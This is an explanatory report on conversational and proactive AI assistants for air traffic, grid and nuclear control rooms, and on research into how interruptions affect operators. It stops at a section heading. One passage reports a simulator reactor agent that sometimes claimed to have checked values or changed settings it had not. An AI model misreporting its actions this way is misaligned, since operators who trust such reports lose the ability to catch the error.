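# Conversational AI assistants in safety-critical control rooms and the cost of interruptions

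## What do control room operators do, and what is a conversational assistant?

In a control room, a few people watch and steer something too large or too dangerous to handle up close, such as a region's air traffic, an electricity grid or a nuclear plant. The people on duty, such as air traffic controllers, are called operators. These rooms are safety-critical, meaning that a mistake can kill people or leave a city without power. A conversational assistant is software that takes typed or spoken questions in ordinary language and replies the same way. Engineers are now building such assistants for control rooms, and some of them can also start a conversation. How useful an unprompted message is depends heavily on what the operator is doing when it arrives.

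### A radar controller and a sector of aircraft

An area controller looks after flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent, within a block of airspace called a sector. The radar screen shows each aircraft as a symbol with a small tag giving its call sign (its name on the radio), altitude and speed. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes the work as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. While scanning, the controller looks at each aircraft in turn for a second or two and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute.

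Suppose a controller notices during the scan that a pilot wants to climb through the altitude of another aircraft nearby. The two paths diverge a little further on, so the controller clears the first aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below the second, and plans to clear it for the rest of the climb once the two are safely apart. The controller has to remember the second clearance while scanning the other aircraft, and phone calls and radio transmissions often interrupt the scan.

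Much of what a controller hears comes over the radio. According to *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025), the signal has a narrow bandwidth, to stay compatible with old equipment, and picks up interference; people without training often cannot follow it at all. Controllers also use telephones. Alqahtani, who visited three North American air traffic facilities for *Improving the Management of Controllers' Interruptions through the Working Awareness Interruption Tool* (2014), describes a touch panel with separate buttons for radio, hot lines and ordinary calls. In the equipment described in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), when the computer projected that two aircraft would come too close, their tags blinked and an alarm sounded.

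Two people normally share a sector. One talks to the pilots. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the US controllers' handbook, also makes that person responsible for scanning the display, handing flights over to the next sector and making sure every instruction is entered into the computer. The other person handles the phone lines and much of the planning, and listens to the radio when there is no more important work to do. Sometimes one person does both jobs.

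The number of aircraft is only a rough guide to how busy a controller is. A level flight that crosses no other aircraft's path may need only two radio calls, one on entering the sector and one on leaving. A thunderstorm or an emergency takes more work, and controllers told Alqahtani that coordinating with other facilities could also fill their time.

### A grid operator and the loss of one line

*Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), written by IBEW Local 1245, the union whose members work there, describes the control room in Reno, Nevada, as dim and quiet, with a hum of computers and low talk on headsets. Much of the operators' work is imagining things that have not happened.

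*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a training simulator. Three power lines connect the same two places. One is out of service, and each of the others carries about 70% of the power it can carry without overheating. If one of the two failed, the last line would have to carry both loads, or about 140% of its limit. Protective equipment would disconnect it, its power would shift to other lines, and those might disconnect in turn, which is one way a regional blackout can start.

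The operator can do this sum in a moment, and then checks it with a program that removes each piece of equipment from a model of the grid in turn and recalculates the flows. The program calculates an overload of 34.8%, a little under the mental estimate of 40%, presumably because some of the power would take another route. The operator then looks for a remedy. Switching equipment or lines costs nothing, so operators try that before paying to change which power stations run, and they cut customers off only in an emergency.

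NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, requires an assessment of this kind at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, as Anderson and colleagues report, and in the western interconnection a single run can cover more than 9,000 possible failures. When a run finds no problem, the operator doesn't have to act on it.

A small or mid-sized grid company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, which operators see on maps, charts, alarm logs and a wall display. Talking matters at least as much, because most control actions involve operators speaking with field crews and other control centres. NYISO, which runs New York's grid, cannot start or stop a power station itself, so its operators stay in constant touch with the companies that can. In Reno, operators may be talking to people working near lines at up to 500,000 volts. A lead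 operator told IBEW Local 1245 that if someone in the field sounds overwhelmed, "we slow it down".

Control rooms stop being quiet in bad weather. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

### A plant operator and an alarm

A nuclear control room has hundreds of annunciators, which are labelled tiles that flash while a horn sounds whenever a measurement passes a set limit. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes how staff should respond to an unexpected alarm. The operator silences the horn and reports the alarm aloud to the supervisor. The supervisor repeats the report back, and the operator confirms that it is correct. The operator takes any immediate action the alarm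 calls for, checks that no second alarm came in at the same time, and presses a button to stop the flashing. The next step is to follow the written procedure for that alarm, which includes checking other instruments to find out whether the alarm is genuine. A second operator should generally do these later steps so that the first can keep watching the reactor.

A single alarm occupies the operator's ears, voice, eyes and hands, and takes some of two colleagues' time. Operators also report readings in a fixed order: the name of the quantity, its value, the units and the trend.

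This works when alarms come one at a time, as they mostly do in steady running. It fails after a trip, the sudden shutdown of a reactor. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, found that at one plant about 125 annunciators, a third of those installed, went off in the first ten minutes after a trip with no complications. Designers had mostly defined "normal" as steady running at full power, so even a shutdown that went as intended set off many alarms. Operators often ignored the alarms at first and worked from other displays, and in some plants they repeatedly silenced the horns so they could hear each other. These figures are more than twenty years old. Digital systems can filter alarms better, but EPRI also warned that they make new alarms very easy to add.

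### Some terms for the operator's side

The primary task is whatever work the operator is doing when an interruption arrives. If the phone rings while a plant operator is partway through an alarm procedure, the procedure is the primary task, even if the call turns out to matter more.

Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the work demands. It can be low an hour before a reactor trip and is very high in the ten minutes after it. Lin, Matthews and colleagues point out in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology* that workload changes in kind as well as amount and is hard to define and measure. Counting alarms or aircraft measures it only indirectly.

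Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Air traffic controllers call it "the picture". The three parts come from the researcher Mica Endsley, and the grid example includes all of them. The operator sees that one line is out and the other two are at 70%, understands that there is too little spare capacity to absorb a failure, and foresees the overload. People can pass some of this awareness on to others. In AEMO's *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller*, an Australian grid controller describes starting every 12-hour shift with a summary from the colleague who is leaving.

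Most failures of situation awareness in aviation happen at the first step, according to work by Endsley and others that Alqahtani reviews. The person never takes in the relevant fact, either because it wasn't presented properly or because too much else was on display. An extra message could fix the first problem but make the second worse.

A false alarm is a message about a problem that does not exist or does not need the operator. A common example in a plant is a measurement that hovers near its limit and repeatedly sets off the same horn. A miss is a failure to report a problem the operator needed to know about. The grid program that tests 9,000 failures can produce a miss because it compares the steady states before and after each failure and assumes the grid moves safely between them. The loss of a large generator can cause power swings that split the grid, and the program might show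 no violation.

False alarms can also lead people to overlook real ones. The NRC manual tells operators to be especially careful while a nuisance alarm is repeating, because people naturally assume that the next horn is the same alarm.

### What the assistant is made of

Most conversational assistants are built on a large language model, an AI system that produces language. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text by having it predict the next fragment and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The trained model responds to a question by producing a likely continuation, fragment by fragment, and with further training that continuation is usually a sensible answer. Developers can also train it on specialist text. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a design for a grid operator's assistant, proposes doing this in three stages, starting with general power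 engineering, then control room procedures and standards, and finally the records of the particular utility.

The model's training doesn't cover the current state of the grid, so engineers connect the model to other software. When the operator asks a question, a program looks up recent alarms and the relevant page of the operating instructions, adds them to the question, and sends it all to the model, which uses this text to write its reply. The model can also request a tool, such as a simulation of the power flows. The software runs the simulation and returns the result to the model as text. Kroposki outlines such a system, with a language model connected to an alarm database, operating instructions and simulation tools.

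The lookup is useful because operators have so many rules to consult. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages when Choi and colleagues wrote, and there are regional and company rules as well. The simulation lets the operator check the language model's answers against a physical calculation, since the model can write a fluent, confident sentence that is false. In their design, the operator makes the final decision because the software bears no legal responsibility and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

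A spoken assistant also needs a recognition model to turn speech into text and a synthesis model to turn the reply into sound, though some newer systems go directly from sound to sound. Control room speech is awkward to process. *V2TATC* (2026) used a speech recognition model to transcribe recordings from eight air traffic frequencies in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers then had to convert a spoken "Air France" into the code AFR and number words into numerals, and search across neighbouring lines because a call sign can be split between two transmissions. Transcription took longer than any other stage of the study. Because the recordings were archived, this is weak evidence about the speed of a live assistant, but the study does show that a transcript is of limited use until software has matched each sentence to an aircraft.

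### Answering, advising and speaking unasked

At its simplest, an assistant answers questions, such as what the limit on a line is or which procedure covers an alarm. It can also give advice when asked. In a sample exchange on Kroposki's slides, the operator asks the assistant to check the alarms and run some simulations. The assistant replies with proposals, such as re-running the power flow or changing the output of power stations, and the operator can answer yes or no to each. An assistant that does only these things is reactive, meaning that it speaks or writes only when asked.

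A proactive assistant can start an exchange itself. It might report, without being asked, that two lines are filling up. Kroposki lists "proactive" among the qualities of the future control room.

A single line of text can determine whether an assistant is reactive. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes instructions for a language model playing the controller near Palo Alto airport, in California. One set includes "Wait for pilot calls", which makes the model's behaviour reactive. Under the same set, the model should also give traffic advisories "when appropriate", which leaves the timing to the model.

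A language model produces nothing until another program sends it text, so the designer of a proactive assistant has to choose what triggers it, such as a timer, a new alarm or a change in the data. The designer also has to decide whether all of its output should reach the operator. Alarms also appear unprompted, but an experienced operator can take in a lit tile at a glance, while a sentence takes time to hear or read and may call for a reply.

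Human colleagues have ways of handling interruptions. In a small airport tower, Alqahtani found a portable radio with the volume turned down and a green light that came on whenever the radar controller's frequency was in use. Tower staff used the light to judge whether it was a good moment to call. If they called at a bad moment, the radar controller could say "stand by", and they would know to end the call.

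An assistant may detect two other aircraft on converging paths while a controller is holding half a climb instruction in memory. The controller may notice them in forty seconds without help, or a phone call may interrupt first. A message now could prevent a collision, but it could also make the controller forget the unfinished instruction. The assistant has to determine whether the warning is worth the interruption, and unless someone has built a signal that shows when the controller can be interrupted, it has to do so without one.

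## Which assistants are being built for control rooms, and who starts the exchange?

As of late 2026, most control room assistants that can hold a conversation are prototypes, and most of those wait for the operator to begin. Honeywell's assistant for industrial plants and an air traffic planning tool at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are the furthest into real use. Both send messages unprompted, but published accounts of them describe alerts and recommendations, not conversation. A Korean agent for nuclear reactors speaks first and can hold a conversation, but it has only run in a simulator.

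### Assistants that wait for a question

Choi and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory describe how an operator would use their grid assistant, eGridGPT. The operator asks a question, and the language model reads it alongside the control room's measurements and latest study of possible failures, then drafts some actions. Before the operator sees them, software tests them on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid, and forwards only the most workable ones. The operator judges these and can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, after which the simulation runs again. A further check removes any action, such as disconnecting a critical line, that could cause serious trouble. The operator then sees the remaining actions and makes the decision.

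Most of the checking happens in the background, so it doesn't take up the operator's attention. But one question can produce two sets of options to read, and the first arrives before the last safety check. Choi and colleagues don't say how long the whole loop would take, which matters on a grid whose measurements change every few seconds.

In 2024 eGridGPT was a concept with one preliminary result. Grid companies keep one model of the network for live operation and another for planning, and the same equipment often has different names in the two. A small language model matched the names in about a minute, a job that usually takes staff several weeks. The work is useful, but no operator was waiting for the answer. The plan includes testing eGridGPT on the certification exam that grid operators have to pass.

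Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, also explored how several specialised AI agents could share the work. GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, already has this structure. *GridMind* describes one agent that schedules power production and another that uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and work out which equipment could fail and how far the outages might spread. Language models interpret the operator's request, coordinate the agents and explain the results in plain language. Established calculation tools produce the numbers, and the system verifies them before showing them to the user.

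The researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5. Argonne reports consistently correct results but gives no figures, and it does not describe any trial with operators on shift. In Argonne's account, the operator always starts the conversation.

Chatterjee (2025), in *Voice Assistants in Grid Control Rooms*, argues that operators should have assistants they can talk to. She is a vice president at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, and chairs the committee on system operation at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. An operator may have to click through several screens to find the grid's frequency, which shows whether supply and demand are in balance. With a voice assistant, the operator could just ask. New operators could also get spoken step-by-step guidance in their first months.

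Chatterjee would also let the assistant speak without being asked. Instead of sounding an alarm, it could read out important changes, such as a shift in renewable output. She expects this to keep operators informed without drawing their attention from other tasks. That expectation is the weakest part of her case, because an operator on the phone to a field crew would have two voices to follow, and she offers no trial showing that spoken updates work. She does acknowledge that the software could mishear commands because of a noisy room, regional accents or technical vocabulary. In January 2025 she knew of no voice assistant sold with grid software, and MISO itself was piloting a chatbot that defined terms.

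The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has designed a spoken assistant for reactors. It is interested in one because small modular reactors each produce less power, so a site needs several. A conventional control room has a team of five for one reactor, and many developers want a smaller team to look after more than one. *Application of Large Language Model for Natural Language-based Human-System Interaction* (Kim, Yeom and Yu, 2024) describes the design, in which a language model takes the operator's spoken request and picks a function that reads a value or moves a valve. The system replies in both text and speech so that the operator can check that it understood, similar to the repeat-back routine that plant staff already use with each other.

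The model handled all 56 variables and 14 components that Kim and colleagues tried, but they used only typed, clearly worded commands. When they reported, they had not yet tested it on unclear speech over the noise of an alarm.

By May 2025 the KAERI group had an agent that could carry out longer operations in a training simulator. In *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), a person and the agent each heated up the simulated reactor ten times, and the agent was 7.15% faster. When following a written procedure, the agent asked the user to confirm each step. But it sometimes reported that it had checked a value or changed a setting when it hadn't, and carried out the step only when the researchers told it to again. In a real control room this fault would be worse than a slow answer, because an operator who believed the report would have no reason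 to check it.

### A language model takes the reactor operators' exam

US reactor operators have to score at least 80% on a written exam, with no rounding up. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave a language model fourteen past versions of the exam's general engineering section, each with about 50 multiple-choice questions, some with diagrams. They chose Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on one workstation, because plant owners often can't send plant documents to another company's servers. That restriction rules out the strongest commercial models.

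They tested the model without changes, with a program that looked up relevant passages in engineering handbooks, and after further training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations by a stronger model. The table gives the best result for each set-up.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model as it came | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook look-up | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
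| With further training | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| With further training and look-up | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

Guessing would score 25%. The best version scores almost exactly the pass mark, so relying on it would be like relying on a candidate who fails nearly half the time. Its score may also be slightly too high, because although the researchers removed practice questions that matched the exam's wording, about five questions in each paper were altered versions of ones in the practice bank.

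These papers leave out emergency procedures and the rules of any particular plant. A human candidate also has to pass a second written exam about the plant and an operating test. Every exam question calls for an answer, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a proactive assistant can judge when to speak.

### Assistants that speak first

Honeywell (2026) put its Experion Operations Assistant on sale in March 2026, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies. The assistant adds to a plant's existing control system and combines live readings with past data. When it predicts a problem, it alerts the operator on their usual console. Honeywell's 2025 brochure, *Experion Operations Assistant*, also describes a timeline of planned and predicted events and a display that gathers the relevant data when an alarm goes off. Industry USA's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition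 platform* lists the assistant as a module of a larger Honeywell product.

Honeywell states that language models analyse the data to "proactively advise operators of impending issues". By that description, the assistant starts the exchange. Neither the brochure nor the launch notice mentions a chat window or speech, so it isn't clear whether the operator can ask it questions.

According to the brochure, an expert or senior operator has to approve the assistant's analysis and recommendations before the operator on duty sees them. Presumably the expert approves types of advice in advance, since there would be little time to review a warning about something due in ten minutes.

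The performance figures come from Honeywell and its customer. At the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, according to Honeywell (2025). Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), citing TotalEnergies engineer Frederic Robert, reports that the events were pressure dips and that operators used the time to shut off less important processes and keep a compressor running. Robert thought a warning of 15 to 25 minutes could be better still. Honeywell reports an average warning of only 5 to 10 minutes across its pilots.

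A warning 12 minutes ahead lets an operator finish a phone call first, which an alarm horn may not allow. But these averages include only predictions that came true. Neither company's account gives the number of false alarms or missed dips. A system with five correct warnings and fifty false ones could have the same 12-minute average, but operators would probably have stopped reading its alerts.

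KAERI's newer reactor agent also starts the exchange. Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, describe the group's earlier agent as "demand-driven", because it could do nothing about an abnormal reading until someone typed a question. They added a separate program that monitors the simulated reactor and alerts the agent when a reading crosses a set limit. The agent writes a short report for the operator, proposes a plan and asks for approval. Another language model step classifies the operator's reply as approval, refusal or a question, and the agent acts only after approval. Operators can also give it commands at any time.

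Han and colleagues tested two situations, a control rod that was too low and reactor power that was too high. They caused each one by hand ten times. In all twenty runs, the agent reported the problem, waited for approval and corrected it.

In every run, a fixed rule triggered the message and the language model only wrote it, so the system is close to an ordinary alarm with an explanation and a proposed remedy attached. One of the rules fired whenever power reached 100%, which is normal full power. A real plant would need a different limit, or the agent would keep interrupting operators during normal operation. The researchers note that users can adjust the limits.

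The prototype also handles only one incident at a time and may delay or miss a new alert while it is busy. That would be a serious fault after a reactor trip, when a hundred alarms can arrive in ten minutes. The trial didn't measure the operator's workload or what the operator had to put aside to read the report. Han and colleagues plan to measure workload in later tests with several reactors, where a supervising agent would rank competing alerts and queue the requests for approval.

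Argonne's PRO-AID monitors a plant continuously and uses language models to notify staff when something seems wrong and to explain it, according to Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*. The article relays a press report, so it is thin evidence of how the tool behaves in a working control room.

### An assistant that lets either side start

RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, has given the most thought to letting either the operator or the assistant start an exchange. In the design described in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), the operator might ask for help with an overloaded line, and the assistant might report a risk or ask what the operator meant. The paper leaves open whether the assistant should speak or write.

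RTE's operators work with dozens of screens, and each application raises its own alarms. Marot and colleagues would put everything into a single interface, organised as a list of tasks. Software combines the alarms and forecasts about each problem into one task, which shows its priority, the time left to deal with it, the people involved and possible remedies. The assistant can add tasks for problems it predicts, and the operator can add others or change the order. The interface keeps track of progress, so an operator can pause a task to deal with something else and then come back to it.

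One of their examples shows why the timing is difficult. At 7:00 an operator sees two forecast problems. The first might overload some lines at 9:00, and three remedies would still work after it happened. The second might occur at 8:30, and its only remedy has to start beforehand, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide and can't wait for a better forecast. A new simulation at 8:00 shows that the 9:00 problem has gone away, so an assistant that had raised both problems at 7:00 would have interrupted the operator once unnecessarily.

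Marot and colleagues want the assistant to consider what the operator is doing, how much attention the operator can spare and what the message would achieve. In tense periods it should start fewer exchanges, use fewer words and be easier to dismiss. They admit this is hard because software has to infer much of the operator's situation from indirect signs. They propose asking operators for feedback. They offer no formula for weighing these factors, though a later section describes a competition that gave grid agents a limited budget of alarms.

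Part of the 2020 design framework has since become software. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, worked with RTE, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, the telecoms company Orange and the railway company SNCF on a project called Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) describes the resulting open-source platform, InteractiveAI, which companies can adapt to their own control rooms. The institute lists four transfers of the technology, with RTE among the recipients, and says they prepare the way for industrial use. This suggests that the assistants were not yet routine equipment in September 2025.

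### The FAA's planning tool

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in a limited mode around Washington. Zawodny (2026), in *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports*, lists the first airports as Baltimore/Washington, Dulles and Reagan National. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reports that in June the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for software and AI for its national Command Center.

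SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) explains that SMART predicts where congestion or bad weather will cause trouble and recommends changes in advance. It is meant for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights, not for the controllers who talk to pilots. Managers at local facilities can accept or decline its scheduling suggestions. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported a plan to begin with traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and to find problems before flights take off.

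The FAA's wording can make SMART sound more involved in live air traffic control than it is. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Controllers use "conflict" to mean two aircraft on course to come too close, but the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, appears to use it for clashes between plans. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, and they may not discover a clash until a flight is at the gate or in the air.

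None of these accounts mentions typed questions or speech. SMART makes recommendations without being asked, but on this evidence it is not a conversational assistant.

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the member of Congress whose district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend it. He had learned that controllers had no part in its design and received no training before the launch. He also objected that the government had told the public very little, in a region where a midair collision had killed people the year before. Beyer wanted the suspension to last at least until controllers had given their views and independently verified stress tests had shown the system was safe. He cited a Politico report that airlines were privately alarmed by the speed of the rollout. In the FAA's announcement, however, the heads of four large airlines praised SMART.

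The FAA says that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, and that agency staff review every recommendation. It also expects the tool to reduce delays and the stress on controllers. The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that better tools would lead to better decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*.

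Human review addresses the worry that software will direct aircraft by itself, but it does less to address Beyer's complaint about training, because a reviewer has to know when a recommendation is likely to be wrong. A change that a manager accepts also affects controllers further along the route, who have to handle the resulting traffic. By 2 October, Beyer had spoken with Bedford and said the conversation had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

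## What does an interruption cost an operator?

An unrequested message takes an operator seconds to read or hear, and resuming the primary task usually takes a couple more. Sometimes the operator also forgets something during the interruption. Psychologists have measured both the delay and the forgetting, though mostly in students. Forgetting is harder to predict than the delay, and in a control room it can do far more damage.

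### From the alert to the next action

Suppose the phone rings while a grid operator is working through a list of overloaded lines. The ringing is the alert, and the call is the interrupting task. The operator may finish reading an entry before picking up. The time between the first ring and the pick-up is the interruption lag. After hanging up, the operator has to find the list again and work out where to continue. The time between the end of the call and the next action on the list is the resumption lag. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) set out this timeline in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, with a phone call as their example.

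The interruption lag is useful because the operator already knows about the interruption but can still think about the primary task. For example, an operator can let the phone ring once more while making a note. Trafton and colleagues point out that even someone who hears a fire alarm may save their files before leaving. Office workers also tend to reach a natural stopping point, or breakpoint, before they turn to an interruption.

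An assistant's design largely determines how long this lag can be. An operator can leave a line of text in the corner of a screen unread for a minute. If a loudspeaker starts a message without warning, an operator who wants to catch the first word has no lag, although a chime a few seconds earlier would create one.

The Australian Psychological Society distinguishes interruptions from distractions, in which a person attends to something else without stopping the original task, as when a driver talks on the phone. By this definition, an assistant distracts but does not interrupt a controller who half-listens to it while scanning. The experiments in this section all stopped the primary task completely, so they are a poor guide to the effects of this kind of distraction.

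### Why an unfinished task is hard to pick up again

Trafton and colleagues explain the resumption lag with a theory of memory for goals, which Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton had published in 2002. A goal is an intention to do something, such as clearing an aircraft for the rest of its climb. Every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the goal with the highest activation decides what the person does next. Activation rises when the person thinks about the goal and falls as time passes. In simplified form:

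activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, T is the number of seconds since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The theory allows for about ten of these recalls a second. If a controller concentrates on a goal for one second, n is 10, T is 1 and the activation is ln(10), or 2.3. Then a message from an assistant takes over the controller's attention. After another 24 seconds, T is 25 and the activation has fallen to ln(10/5), or 0.7. If the message gave the controller a new goal four seconds earlier, and the controller concentrated on it just as hard, the new goal's activation is ln(10/2), or 1.6. The controller therefore carries on with the new goal instead of returning to the old one.

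Concentrating harder beforehand has a limited effect. Doubling the number of recalls only makes up for a fourfold increase in time, so 20 recalls would leave the old goal's activation at 1.4, which is still too low. According to the theory, a suspended goal can't come back without a cue, such as the aircraft's tag on the radar screen, because the interruption's goal is more recent and has faded less. Seeing the tag adds activation to any goal the controller has linked to it.

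The figures above are only illustrative, and the simplified formula is meant for delays of up to a few tens of seconds. The theory predicts that operators can shorten the resumption lag if they use the interruption lag to fix the next step in mind or review what they have just done, while the relevant cues are still in view.

### Two seconds to get going again

*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) tested this on 96 students. The students ran a simulated tank campaign, choosing targets and loading tanks with limited fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds with a different task, sorting radar targets into friendly and hostile. The game then came back as the students had left it, except that the software had moved the mouse pointer to a corner and deselected the window they had been using.

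In normal play, the students' actions were 1.9 seconds apart on average. After an interruption, they took 3.8 seconds to make their first action. Altmann and Trafton excluded gaps of under a second from the normal average, which raised it, so the true difference was probably a bit larger.

The students' total scores showed no clear pattern. People may make up for lost seconds later, and Altmann and Trafton mention a study of office workers who seemed to work more efficiently between interruptions. An operator can catch up on paperwork this way, but catching up later helps a controller less if two aircraft needed attention during the lost seconds.

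The experiment also tested whether visual cues from the game helped the students resume it after an interruption. A symbol warned them of each interruption two, four, six or eight seconds in advance, with a separate group of 24 for each length of warning. Half of each group could still see the game during the warning, while the other half saw a blank screen. Seeing the game made no difference with two or four seconds' warning. The result was borderline with six seconds, and with eight seconds the students who could see the game resumed faster.

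The results may mean that people need six to eight seconds to find a cue and link it to what they want to do next, but the evidence is fairly weak. When Altmann and Trafton analysed all four groups together, the effect of the cues narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap at eight seconds also seems to have opened because the students with the blank screen got slower, possibly from boredom, rather than because the others got faster. Still, a designer would be sensible to assume that a one-second chime is too short to be of much use, and that a pop-up window shouldn't cover the operator's work.

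### Losing one's place

An interruption can also make someone resume at the wrong point. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) studied this with 300 students and a repeating sequence of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, the student reported whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics; for N, whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it; and for R, whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember.

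After every six steps or so, the computer interrupted without warning and made the student type a few characters.

| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step straight afterwards | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two letters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

An interruption of less than three seconds, about as long as it takes to silence a phone or read a short alert, doubled the rate of errors.

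The error rate rose only on the first step after an interruption. Students who chose the right step were no more likely than usual to give a wrong answer in it, so the interruptions had made students lose their place rather than making them generally careless. The students gave little sign of realising this. They took 3.04 seconds over the first step after a longer interruption, compared with 2.73 seconds for later steps, and they didn't slow down at all after a shorter one.

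The shorter interruptions took no longer than a normal step in the sequence. If goals only faded with time, typing two letters should have been no worse than doing one more step. Altmann and colleagues therefore suggest that working on one step keeps the next one active in memory, and that turning to something else immediately stops this. If they are right, shortening an assistant's messages will save time but won't remove the risk of error.

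After the 4.4-second interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, whereas in uninterrupted work skipping was more common. A plant operator who made the same mistakes might adjust a valve twice or leave out a check. But an operator working from a printed procedure can mark each step as they finish it. The researchers designed their task to make it easy to lose one's place, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to a control room.

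### What warning and practice change

In 2003, Trafton and colleagues tested the value of a warning before an interruption. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory played the tank game, eight with eight seconds' warning of each interruption and nine with none. They all thought aloud so that the researchers could hear whether they were preparing to resume. Those with a warning prepared more and resumed the game faster, even though nobody had told them that preparing might help.

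The people without a warning resumed faster with practice. People therefore seem to adapt somewhat to abrupt interruptions, and a trial that covers only an operator's first hour with an assistant may overstate the delay. But the groups were very small, and faster resumption doesn't mean that people forget less.

Some messages can be delayed for eight seconds while the operator is alerted that one is coming. When Honeywell's assistant predicts a pressure dip 12 minutes ahead, it could easily give this notice first. But a warning that two aircraft are about to collide has to interrupt the controller immediately.

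Interruptions can also help. Altmann and colleagues cite research in which interruptions made people more alert or broke up long, monotonous work when their attention would otherwise have drifted. An operator on a quiet night shift might do better with an occasional message than with none.

### Deferred tasks on a moving radar picture

Unlike the tank game, which stopped while the students were away, a radar picture keeps changing during an interruption. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 3.6 nautical miles in 27 seconds. Two flying towards each other would be 7.2 miles closer, more than the 5 miles that controllers in the following experiments had to keep between aircraft at similar altitudes. A controller returning after 27 seconds has to find out what has changed before resuming the old plan.

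Controllers also have many deferred tasks, which they intend to do later and must remember without a reminder. A typical example is the second half of a climb clearance. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, compared how interruptions affect two kinds of deferred task. They ran two experiments with 60 students in each, according to *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* (Dolan, 2018), a news article that includes an interview with Wilson. The students accepted aircraft into a simulated sector, handed them over to the next sector, and changed their altitudes to keep them apart.

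In the deferred conflict task, the students had to remember to return to a pair of aircraft on converging paths and separate them. In the deferred handoff task, they had to remember to press a different key instead of the usual one when a particular aircraft left the sector. Between the instruction and the action, the computer sometimes interrupted them for 27 seconds with a blank screen, a demanding memory exercise or a different sector to control.

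Students were slower to return to the deferred conflict after a blank screen, and the memory exercise and the second sector didn't slow them any further. But students were more likely to forget the conflict altogether after managing the second sector than after a blank screen. Wilson and colleagues concluded from a statistical model of the response times that this was real forgetting and not just slowness. None of the interruptions affected the deferred handoff.

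These results don't fit the idea that people cope with an interruption by rehearsing what they need to do next. A student looking at a blank screen for 27 seconds can keep repeating "separate those two", while the memory exercise leaves little room for it, yet the delay was the same. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* (Wilson, Farrell and colleagues, 2016), which seems to be an early report of the first experiment, suggests that most of the delay came from having to take in a changed radar picture. If so, an assistant could help by showing operators what changed while they were dealing with its message.

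The extra forgetting after the second sector matters more for assistants. Managing other aircraft presumably interfered with the students' memory of the pair they had left. Nearly everything a control room assistant has to report will be about aircraft, power lines or valves, the same kinds of things the operator is trying to remember.

### Why the handoff survived

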